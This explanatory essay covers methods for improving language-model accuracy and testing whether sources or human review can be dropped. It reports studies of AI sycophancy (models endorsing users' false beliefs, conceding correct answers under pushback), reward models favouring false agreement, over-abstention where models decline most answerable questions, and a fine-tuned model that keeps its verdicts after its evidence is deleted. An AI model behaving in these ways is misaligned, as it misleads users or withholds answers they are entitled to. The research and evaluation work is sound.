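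A reward model can also score corrections higher on average than agreement even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing response to each of the first nine corrections 55% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction 90% of the time. To fit these preferences, the reward model must score the tenth correction so highly that the corrections' average is slightly above the agreeing response's score.

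To test whether real reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added mistaken beliefs to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, false agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The same training signal can therefore make a model more accurate on most questions and less accurate on a large minority. Commercial developers may use better reward models than the public ones tested here.

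Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel better even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that shared misconceptions are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Adding more raters may not help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which quality control that looks for disagreement between them will miss. Ten raters who share one misconception provide little more of a check than one, which is the problem of independence that Reynolds described.

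Developers could subtract a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of one point would keep false agreement at the original 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size prevents an increase in false agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. Someone would also have to know which of the users' beliefs were false. Preference training can teach a model to favour the truth, but raters or some other source must identify what is true.

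### Permission to say "I don't know"

Instructions require far fewer resources than training, and they can greatly change the number of false answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions from PopQA, most of them about obscure subjects. In one run the models received only the questions, and in another they also received an instruction to respond "I don't know" when uncertain. A third, longer prompt asked for a confidence score, stated payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table converts the results to counts per 100 questions.

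| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 45.3 | 51.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, permission to decline | 22.6 | 6.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, longer prompt | 36.4 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 55.5 | 44.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, permission to decline | 47.5 | 22.9 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, longer prompt | 47.9 | 22.7 | 29.4 |
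| Llama 3 8B, question only | 30.5 | 65.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, permission to decline | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, longer prompt | 21.7 | 23.0 | 55.3 |

When given one sentence of permission to abstain, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers that would have been wrong, but also 53% of those that would have been right. With the longer prompt, it withheld 64% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones. Zong and colleagues measured this by asking for a best guess after each abstention. The small Llama model declined to answer almost everything when given the one-sentence permission.

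Which prompt is better for GPT-5 mini depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the two prompts are practically equal, with net scores of 16.2 and 16.4. If each cancels three, the bare-permission prompt still scores 3.5, while the longer prompt falls to −23.7. The longer prompt answered 56% of questions, and about 36% of those answers were wrong. When software instead ranked the model's answers by stated confidence and showed only the top 56%, about 32% were wrong.

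Models don't maximize their expected score when a prompt states the payoffs for answering and declining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 0.4, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 70%. Raising the penalty to 100 points raises that threshold to 99.4%. Yet when Zong and colleagues made this change in a version of the prompt, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for declining to 40 points cut the share to about 29%. The penalty result fits Kalai and colleagues' finding that models respond too little to large penalties.

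The effect of a confidence threshold can also depend on how the instruction is worded. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated level. The prompt they had used for GPT-4o barely affected Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With 13 of the 20 paraphrases they then tried, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. A company that changes models would therefore need to retest its instructions, even if the wording stayed the same.

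Under easier conditions, a plain instruction can be enough. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports that on 50 test items, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave no answers they should have withheld when the prompt told them to abstain if they lacked evidence, but they also declined 10% of the items they could have answered. In Zong and colleagues' tests, the overall error rate changed only modestly when forced guesses were counted, so the prompts mainly changed which answers a user saw.

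### Corrections that models accept

A user who corrects a model may supply a missing fact or may be wrong. Older models often accepted the correction either way. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) challenged right answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and found that Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The challenge gave the model no new information except that the user was doubtful.

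*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) measured how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed their answers to mathematical and medical questions after a challenge. The models moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. The apparent gain depends on how often the challenger was right, and users usually don't have the reference answers that the researchers had.

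Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts every correction. An expert who fixes 15 wrong answers but spoils two right ones raises its accuracy to 93%. A less knowledgeable user who fixes five wrong answers but spoils 15 right ones lowers it to 70%. Making the model resist corrections would limit the harm from the second user, but it would also lose the benefit of the expert's knowledge. It would be better for the model to ask for a reason or look for evidence, because a claim that can be checked is a better basis for changing an answer than a user's confident tone.

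A model that agrees that "books are better than movies" might be flattering the user or might favour books consistently. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) distinguished the two by presenting each claim and its opposite to Llama 3 8B in separate conversations. On topics such as cats against dogs or tea against coffee, the model agreed with both sides, on average 93% of the time, but on books and films it kept to one side. On well-established facts, it agreed with false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. In this small test of 25 topics, the model deferred to the user mostly on matters of taste. However, the statements were brief and the errors well known, and a model would be more likely to accept a user's mistake about an obscure drug dose.

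### How much a choice among drafts can add

Instead of writing a correction, a person can ask for several drafts and pick one. The pseudonymous writer Janus, in essays on curating text from language models, treated such choices as a measurable amount of information. Picking one of n drafts supplies at most

log₂ n bits

so picking one of eight supplies at most 3 bits, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. If the drafts say the same thing in different words, the choice adds nothing on that point. Specifying one day of the year takes about 8.5 bits, which is why a user who types in a missing birthday can contribute more than one who chooses among eight guesses.

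Choosing among eight drafts can raise the chance of any particular answer at most eightfold. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, a set of eight independent drafts will include it only 8% of the time, and even a perfect judge can do no better. If the model is right 30% of the time, the set will include a right answer 94% of the time. Selection therefore works best when the model is often wrong but usually has a reasonable chance of producing a right answer, and when the person can recognise a good one.

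The number of bits a person supplies also doesn't measure how good their choices are. In the earlier example, the original model agreed with a false belief in 20% of its responses. A person who chose among eight drafts and always picked an agreeing one when available would end up with false agreement 83% of the time. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that when a reward model picks the best of N drafts, it amplifies whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. A person who chooses again at every paragraph of a long text can supply hundreds of bits, enough to shape a story or an argument in detail, but the facts in it will improve only if the person chooses by checking them.

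### Adjusting the model from inside

Anyone with access to a model's activations can also steer it by changing them, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. Gupta and Gupta used this method to make small models rely more on a passage. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied it to truthfulness in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained linear probes to tell true answers from false ones using the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between words. They then selected the heads where the probes worked best and, at each new token, shifted those heads' activations in the direction associated with truth. This raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a small chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test of common misconceptions.

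Other methods of this kind can also raise truthfulness or reduce sycophancy while preserving general performance, according to *From Weights to Activations* (2026). But researchers often choose the strength of the shift to suit the test at hand. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed the strength of each method in advance and kept it for every later test, as a company running a service would probably have to do. The table gives accuracy on their multiple-choice hallucination task for Li and colleagues' method and for contrastive activation addition, which adds the average difference between two sets of activations.

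| Model | No steering | Li and colleagues' method | Contrastive addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 58% | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma 7B | 72% | 78% | 88% |

Neither method was reliably better, and a 30-point gain on one model fell to zero on another. Two other methods cut the first Llama model's accuracy to 28%. The benefits could also shrink when the wording around the question changed. For example, assigning the first Llama model a role in the prompt removed more than half of the gain from contrastive addition on a score closely related to accuracy.

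Steering that reduces sycophancy can also make a model less likely to agree with true statements. Buchan steered Llama 3 8B with the average difference between its activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, but agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the second drop. The model had already rejected nearly all the false statements about established facts, so on those questions steering could do little except lower accuracy.

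Sycophantic and factual agreement were distinguishable in the model's activations, but the steering direction affected both. A simple average may be too crude to separate them, and Buchan doesn't claim that better methods would fail the same way. When Buchan doubled the steering strength used in the main test, more than 30% of the responses became unusable, a problem that Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call oversteering in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*.

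Steering can also have side effects that appear only in unfamiliar conditions. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered small models to follow a document when it contradicted their memory. The models became more faithful to the document and could still answer from memory when there wasn't one. But when the researchers supplied irrelevant or misleading text, the steered models were more likely to use it in their answers. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) proposes measuring how steering each behaviour changes every other one, which would show some of these side effects before anyone relies on the method.

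For most users, an instruction is the better first choice because they can't access a commercial model's activations. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that prompts worked better overall than activation steering on three small models. They tested control of style, sentiment and personality, so their result doesn't show which method makes a model more accurate.

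### Why people sometimes lower accuracy

A model that does well alone can do badly when a person steers it. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home.

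| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either question. This was partly because many participants left out important details when describing the case to the model, whereas the models working alone received the whole description. Participants also missed some of the models' correct suggestions, which could appear alongside wrong ones.

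These models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. Even so, the study gives strong reason not to use a model's exam results to predict how well the public will do with it. It gives little support for removing people from medical decisions, because a model can't examine a patient to find a symptom they haven't mentioned.

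*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports the comparisons as g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. If g is 0, the combination does as well as the alternative.

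| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, on decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, on creating content | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. People were worse than the AI at spotting fakes, so they were probably also bad at knowing when to overrule it. On a set of bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%, which suggests that people could tell when to trust the AI.

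The result for creating content is uncertain because few experiments covered it and the gain could have been due to chance. Most of the studies also predate the wide use of chat assistants and involve systems that classify images or predict outcomes. Comparing the human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, since a hospital or firm may not know in advance which is better. Still, the findings explain why adding a reviewer can reduce accuracy. To improve accuracy, the reviewer has to fix more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the model improves and leaves fewer errors to find. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or confidence, so this information doesn't reliably help people judge the model's answers.

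### What users contribute to coding sessions

Coding is the best-documented case of people steering current models at work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that edits files and runs commands. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions in response to each.

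A language model read the transcripts, listed the important decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This fits the view that people decide the aims and leave the details to models, although Claude still made about 30% of the planning decisions. The figures are averages over the whole period, so they can't show whether decisions were moving from people to the model.

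Users' knowledge of the subject mattered more than whether they worked in software. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that task, even if they have never used the programming language. Anthropic called a session a verified success if the user seemed to have achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved work. The results are adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

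| Session outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level. Experts also got about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output from each prompt, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. So effective steering didn't mean steering more often, because a precise instruction lets the agent do more before it needs another one.

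The gap may be overstated, because a model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, and some of the evidence overlaps. The expertise rating considered what users asked Claude to verify, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. Someone who asks for tests may therefore look more expert and more successful, even if the code is no better. The gap is smaller for partial success, which doesn't need hard evidence, and this is consistent with the overlap having an effect. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone went on to use the code. The study supports the claim that knowledgeable users get better results, but it doesn't show how much accuracy their knowledge adds.

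### Whether people are stepping in less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the clearest figures for a decline in interventions. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in Claude Code sessions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. One would expect both changes if the model had improved.

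But fewer interventions can also mean that people notice fewer errors. Suppose the agent makes nine errors per session that need correcting and people catch 60% of them, so they intervene 5.4 times. Interventions could fall to 3.3 because the agent makes only 5.5 such errors and people still catch 60%, leaving 2.2 in the work. They could also fall to 3.3 because the agent still makes nine and people catch only 37%, leaving 5.7. The doubled success rate favours the first explanation, at least for the hardest tasks. This evidence is limited because Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they had succeeded, and the staff may have brought it different work by December.

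Among the wider public, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one prompt and the next), compared with 5% for new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this as not much of an increase, and it is only four more interruptions per 100 turns. Anthropic attributes the difference to new users checking every step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

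These comparisons are between people with different amounts of experience, so a better model can't be the main reason for the difference. It may come from greater trust, or from the product's design, which asks for approval by default until the user changes the setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Because they manually approve fewer actions but interrupt more often, neither count alone shows how much they supervise.

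The longest stretches of independent work also point to a mixture of causes. Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump with each new model if ability alone had driven it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout, so most users were still closely involved.

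The reasons users interrupted Claude are relevant to the forecast that human help will move from facts to aims. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. So users were still deciding what they wanted, but much of what they added when they interrupted was information about the work itself. Some of that information, such as how a company's own system behaves, may not exist in any text the model has seen.

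Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, according to the news site Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The figure doesn't measure how much help each task needed, so a short answer to one question may count the same as an hour of repairs.

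OpenAI's figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the two companies counted different things on different work. The figures would also be compatible if agents were improving while people gave them larger jobs. If an agent that once needed help every two hours now needs it every four, but its users have moved from two-hour tasks to eight-hour ones, interventions per task have risen from one to two. A count per session or per task can therefore rise even as agents need less help with the same work. METR's time horizons also don't show whether agents need less help, since they measure success without human help on tasks chosen for testing.

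Models probably now need less correction on much routine coding, and trust and product settings probably account for part of the fall in supervision. How far this extends beyond software is unclear. Anthropic notes that people can test code and compare versions before releasing it, which makes an agent's mistakes easier to catch. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so a user may stop intervening because they can't easily see what went wrong.

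## Tests of whether sources or human review can be dropped

An organisation can test directly whether a model can work without people, which a fall in interventions doesn't show. Suppose an appliance maker uses a model to answer customers' questions about warranties. Software gives the model the current warranty documents, and an employee checks each draft before it goes out. Keeping the documents current and checking the drafts both cost money, so the company wants to know whether it could drop either.

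### Deciding what counts as an error

The company should first write down which questions the test covers, what counts as an error and how many errors it can accept. Here an error might be any statement about cover, cost or dates that contradicts the terms in force that day, or a missing condition that would change what the customer should do. The company should separately count cases where the model declines to answer, because they take up an employee's time but don't mislead anyone. Reynolds likewise asks evaluators to declare the target and the criterion for improvement in advance, rather than infer them from favourable results.

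A pilot in Utah shows how much the definition of an error can matter. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has interviewed patients who want to renew a prescription and recommended whether to renew it. Physicians check its recommendations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the first five months, and asked for more information about the rest. A second physician then looked at those cases. In 97% of all cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The error rate is 9% if one physician's objection counts as an error, but 3% if both must object. Either definition is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

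The acceptable number of errors depends on what they cost. If checking a draft costs 60p and an average error costs the company and the customer £60 between them, checking pays for itself only when it prevents more than one error per 100 answers. The company could therefore drop the check if doing so adds no more than one error per 100. It might also set a maximum error rate of 4% for every version of the service, whatever the savings.

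### Running the same questions four ways

Next, the company runs each of 1,000 real questions with and without the documents, and with and without the employee's check. The results in the table are invented.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | No review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 100 | 39 |
| With documents | 25 | 17 |

Dropping review adds 8 errors if the documents stay, and dropping the documents adds 22 if review stays. Dropping both adds 83, far more than the 30 that those two comparisons alone might suggest, because reviewers catch most of the errors that the model makes without documents. Statisticians call this an interaction. With a ceiling of 4%, the company could consider dropping either the documents or review, but not both.

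Researchers often vary either sources or human review, but not both. HalluHard compared models with and without search, and the analysis of 106 human–AI experiments compared work with and without people, so neither shows how sources and review affect each other.

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so each version should run more than once. A reviewer who has already seen a question may remember the answer, so different people should check the drafts written with and without documents. Reviewers should have the same time and information they would have at work. Whoever marks the final answers shouldn't know which version produced them. The model should also be allowed to decline to answer in all four versions, because otherwise the versions without documents will measure its tendency to guess.

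### Removing and altering the source

The four-way comparison shows how much the documents help on average, but a model can cite a warranty page and still answer from memory. Reynolds calls a source "decorative" when an answer shows signs of using it but isn't really constrained by it. This may go unnoticed until the warranty changes and the model keeps giving the old terms.

One way to test whether a model relies on its sources is to remove whatever it cites. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, using a method they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation. They give a model a claim and a set of numbered sentences. The model has to decide whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or don't contain enough information, and list the sentences it relied on. Software then deletes those sentences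 and the model answers again, for up to four rounds. A model that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone. But a model may correctly find support for the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, then give the same verdict after the deletion and cite an unrelated sentence.

The table gives results on FEVER, a large set of claims that people wrote to be checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each model kept.

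| Model | Accuracy with all evidence | Kept after first deletion | Kept after fourth deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard fine-tuning | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with deletions | 96% | 1% | 0% |

The model with standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) was as accurate as any in the table, but its answers hardly changed when the evidence was removed. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this. The model probably kept its answers because every claim in its training came with sentences that settled it, so "not enough information" was never the correct answer. Deng and colleagues trained the version in the last row on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without, and taught it to abstain when the evidence was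 missing.

The new training had little effect on accuracy on FEVER, but on a set of climate claims the model scored 75%, compared with 84% after standard fine-tuning. Training a model to rely less on its memory may reduce its accuracy where that memory was good.

A correct verdict after a deletion doesn't always come from memory. FEVER's annotators marked enough evidence to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could settle it, so some evidence may remain after the deletion. Deng and colleagues also tested only models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, so their method is more useful to evaluators than their figures.

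The right conclusion from a removal test depends on the company's questions. If the model accurately answers questions about terms that haven't changed for years without the documents, it may not need them for those questions. But the same result is a warning about next month's terms, since the answers of a model that ignores its documents won't reflect the change.

The company can also alter the source, for example by changing a warranty period from 24 months to 30 in a test copy, and see which figure the model gives. Gupta and Gupta used passages that contradicted the model's memory in this way. Removal and alteration can give different results, because a model may abstain when the page is missing but answer from memory when the page contradicts it. The new value should be plausible, since a model might reasonably reject a warranty of 900 years. The test also needs some changes that shouldn't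 affect the answer, such as a new page number. If the answer changes after those too, the model is probably just unstable.

### Answering only the surer questions

The company could also let the model answer alone when it seems sure and send the rest to an employee. To test this, an evaluator gets a confidence score for each answer, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works out the error rate at each cut-off. Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a curve. Here are some points on an invented curve for the 1,000 answers that the model wrote with documents:

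| Share answered without review | Wrong answers | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 50% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Most confident 80% | 4 | 0.5% |
| Most confident 90% | 9 | 1.0% |
| All | 25 | 2.5% |

The 100 answers with the lowest confidence scores contain 16 of the 25 errors, so an employee who checks only those answers will see most of the errors. If the error rate were 2.5% at every cut-off, the scores would be useless for deciding what to check. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, measures each model at only one cut-off, set by which questions the model declines to answer.

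An evaluator who picks the cut-off that looks best on these 1,000 answers will probably get worse results on the next 1,000, because part of the apparent success was luck. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes an allowance for this. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to long answers from GPT-4. Their method deletes doubtful claims from an answer and keeps the rest:

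1. Split each answer into separate claims.
2. Score each claim. In their best version, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and the score was the number of those answers that contained the claim.
3. Have people mark the claims in a set of test answers as right or wrong.
4. For each test answer, find the lowest cut-off from which deletion is safe, meaning that no wrong claim scores at or above it.
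5. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n test answers and a target error rate of α, choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. In every new answer, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

With 49 test answers and a target error rate of 20%, the position is (49 + 1) × 0.8 = 40. The new answer also has a safe cut-off, but it is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same mix as the test answers, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the combined order. It therefore falls within the first 40 places 80% of the time, and in those cases everything left in the answer is correct. This holds for any model and scoring method, but with bad scores the method has to delete nearly everything.

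Mohri and Hashimoto tried this on 50 questions from each of three sets. For biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the method deleted roughly half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, the share rose by about 15 points, and the method deleted a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by deleting only about a tenth of the claims. In mathematics, though, a later step may depend on a deleted one. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning.

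The guarantee is an average over all questions, so a system that meets an 80% target could be right 95% of the time about famous people and 50% of the time about obscure ones. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their questions into 25 for setting the cut-off and 25 for checking it, the results typically varied by about nine points around the target.

The guarantee also depends on future questions resembling the test questions. More exactly, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. The guarantee no longer applies if the company sets its cut-off using questions about washing machines and then starts selling heat pumps, if the warranty terms change, or if customers start sending the model photographs of faults instead of describing them.

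### How many cases a test needs

A test that finds no errors can still miss a real problem. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is about 5%. An evaluator who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after n cases without an error is 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. A single error among 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%.

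In the warranty test, the version with review but no documents made 39 errors in 1,000 cases. That rate of 3.9% is under the 4% ceiling, but the true rate could be about 5%, so the company would need a larger test before it dropped the documents.

Showing that dropping review adds less than one error per 100 answers takes many more cases, because the evaluator has to measure a small difference between two uncertain rates. If both versions have an error rate p, and d is the largest acceptable difference, the number of cases for each version is

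n = (1.960 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The value 1.960 gives the test at most a 2.5% chance of approving a change that lowers accuracy by d. The value 1.282 gives it a 90% chance of approving a change that has no effect on accuracy. With p = 4% and d = 1 point, each version needs about 8,070 cases.

Running the same cases through both versions can reduce this number. The share of cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then replaces the term 2p(1 − p). If that share is 2%, about 2,100 cases are enough. But if dropping review lowers accuracy by 0.8 points, as it seemed to in the warranty test, the loss is only 0.2 points inside the limit, and the company would need about 25 times as many cases to show that it was acceptable. Keeping the review could then be cheaper than testing enough cases to show that it isn't needed.

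Conformal methods also need a minimum sample, because the target error rate can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of marked answers. With 49 marked answers, the strongest possible guarantee is 98%, and a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999.

### When review stops helping

Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that reviewers fix, and f the share of its correct answers that they spoil. The error rate after review is

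e′ = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

which is the same formula as for a model that checks its own steps. Review helps only if e′ is smaller than e. That requires ec > (1 − e)f, or

e > f / (c + f)

If reviewers fix 70% of errors and spoil 1% of correct answers, they break even when about 1.4% of the answers are wrong before review (0.01/0.71). The table shows what these reviewers would do to 10,000 answers.

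| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Fixed | Introduced | Errors after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 390 | 3.9% |
| 4% | 400 | 280 | 96 | 216 | 2.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 99 | 129 | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 100 | 103 | 1.0% |

The reviewers are equally skilled in every row, but in the last two they spoil more answers than they fix.

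Instead of dropping review when the error rate is low, the company could require reviewers to cite a clause in the warranty before they change an answer. If that cut f to 0.1%, the break-even point would fall to about 0.14%. The company could also have reviewers check only the answers most likely to be wrong. Checking all 1,000 answers leaves 17 errors. Checking only the 100 answers with the lowest confidence leaves about 15, if the reviewers are as good on those as on the rest, because they can't introduce errors into the other 900.

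An evaluator can measure c and f by mixing answers with known errors, and others known to be correct, into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers who know they are being tested may look harder than usual. The evaluator also needs to remeasure c and f as the model improves, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may stop looking carefully.

The rule treats all errors as equal, which can give the wrong verdict. If H is the average harm of the errors that reviewers fix and h the average harm of those they introduce, review reduces total harm when

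e × c × H > (1 − e) × f × h

At an error rate of 1%, reviewers fix 70 errors in 10,000 answers and introduce 99. If the 70 fixed errors include telling customers that a leaking gas cooker is safe, while the 99 new ones are mostly wrong opening hours, review is worthwhile even though it raises the error rate. At an error rate of 4%, reviewers fix 280 errors and introduce 96. If each error they fix would have cost £5 and each one they introduce costs £20, review prevents £1,400 of harm and causes £1,920.

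Utah's figures involve the same kind of trade-off. Of every 100 renewals that Doctronic's system recommended, the first physician queried about nine. The second physician then sided with the system on about six of these and with the first physician on about three. If the second physicians were right, about two-thirds of the queries were mistaken. But a mistaken query usually only delays the patient's renewal, whereas a mistaken renewal could mean taking a drug that is no longer safe for them, so preventing three mistaken renewals could easily be worth six delays.

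The answer also depends on how serious those three mistakes would have been. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page that includes an update from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic assessed its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk. None of the reported cases rated higher than "minor-to-moderate".

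### How tests mislead

If the test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, the model will do unusually well without sources, and the sources will seem unnecessary. FEVER carries this risk because its claims come from Wikipedia. To avoid this, the evaluator can write new questions about facts that arose after training and keep them private. Comparing scores on published and private questions, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience, helps detect leaks.

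A grader that makes the same factual errors as the model can hide the value of sources. Suppose the model gets 10% of answers wrong from memory and 4% wrong with documents. A similar model, used as the grader, accepts half of the errors from memory because it shares those errors. It catches all of the errors made with documents, which are mostly misreadings. The measured error rates are then 5% and 4%, so a six-point benefit looks like one point. Giving the grader the correct answer or the source reduces the problem. People should also check a random sample of the answers the grader accepted, because any errors it missed are among them. Human graders need checking too. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in crowd workers' judgements from earlier studies that they marked the answers themselves.

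Reviewers can also make the same errors as a system when they see only the information it had. In Utah, physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a prescription renewal was appropriate. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who found nothing in the public materials showing that the system can see patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The physicians could notice that a test result was missing, and they sometimes asked for one. But if a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician reading its notes could both approve the renewal, and the test would count this as agreement.

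Test cases may also be easier than real ones. Suppose 90% of real questions are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 20%. The overall error rate is about 2.5%. If only 2% of the test questions are hard, the measured rate is about 0.9%. Testing on a random sample of real questions avoids this bias. An evaluator can also include extra hard questions to measure their error rate more precisely, as long as they weight hard questions in the overall rate by how often they occur in practice.

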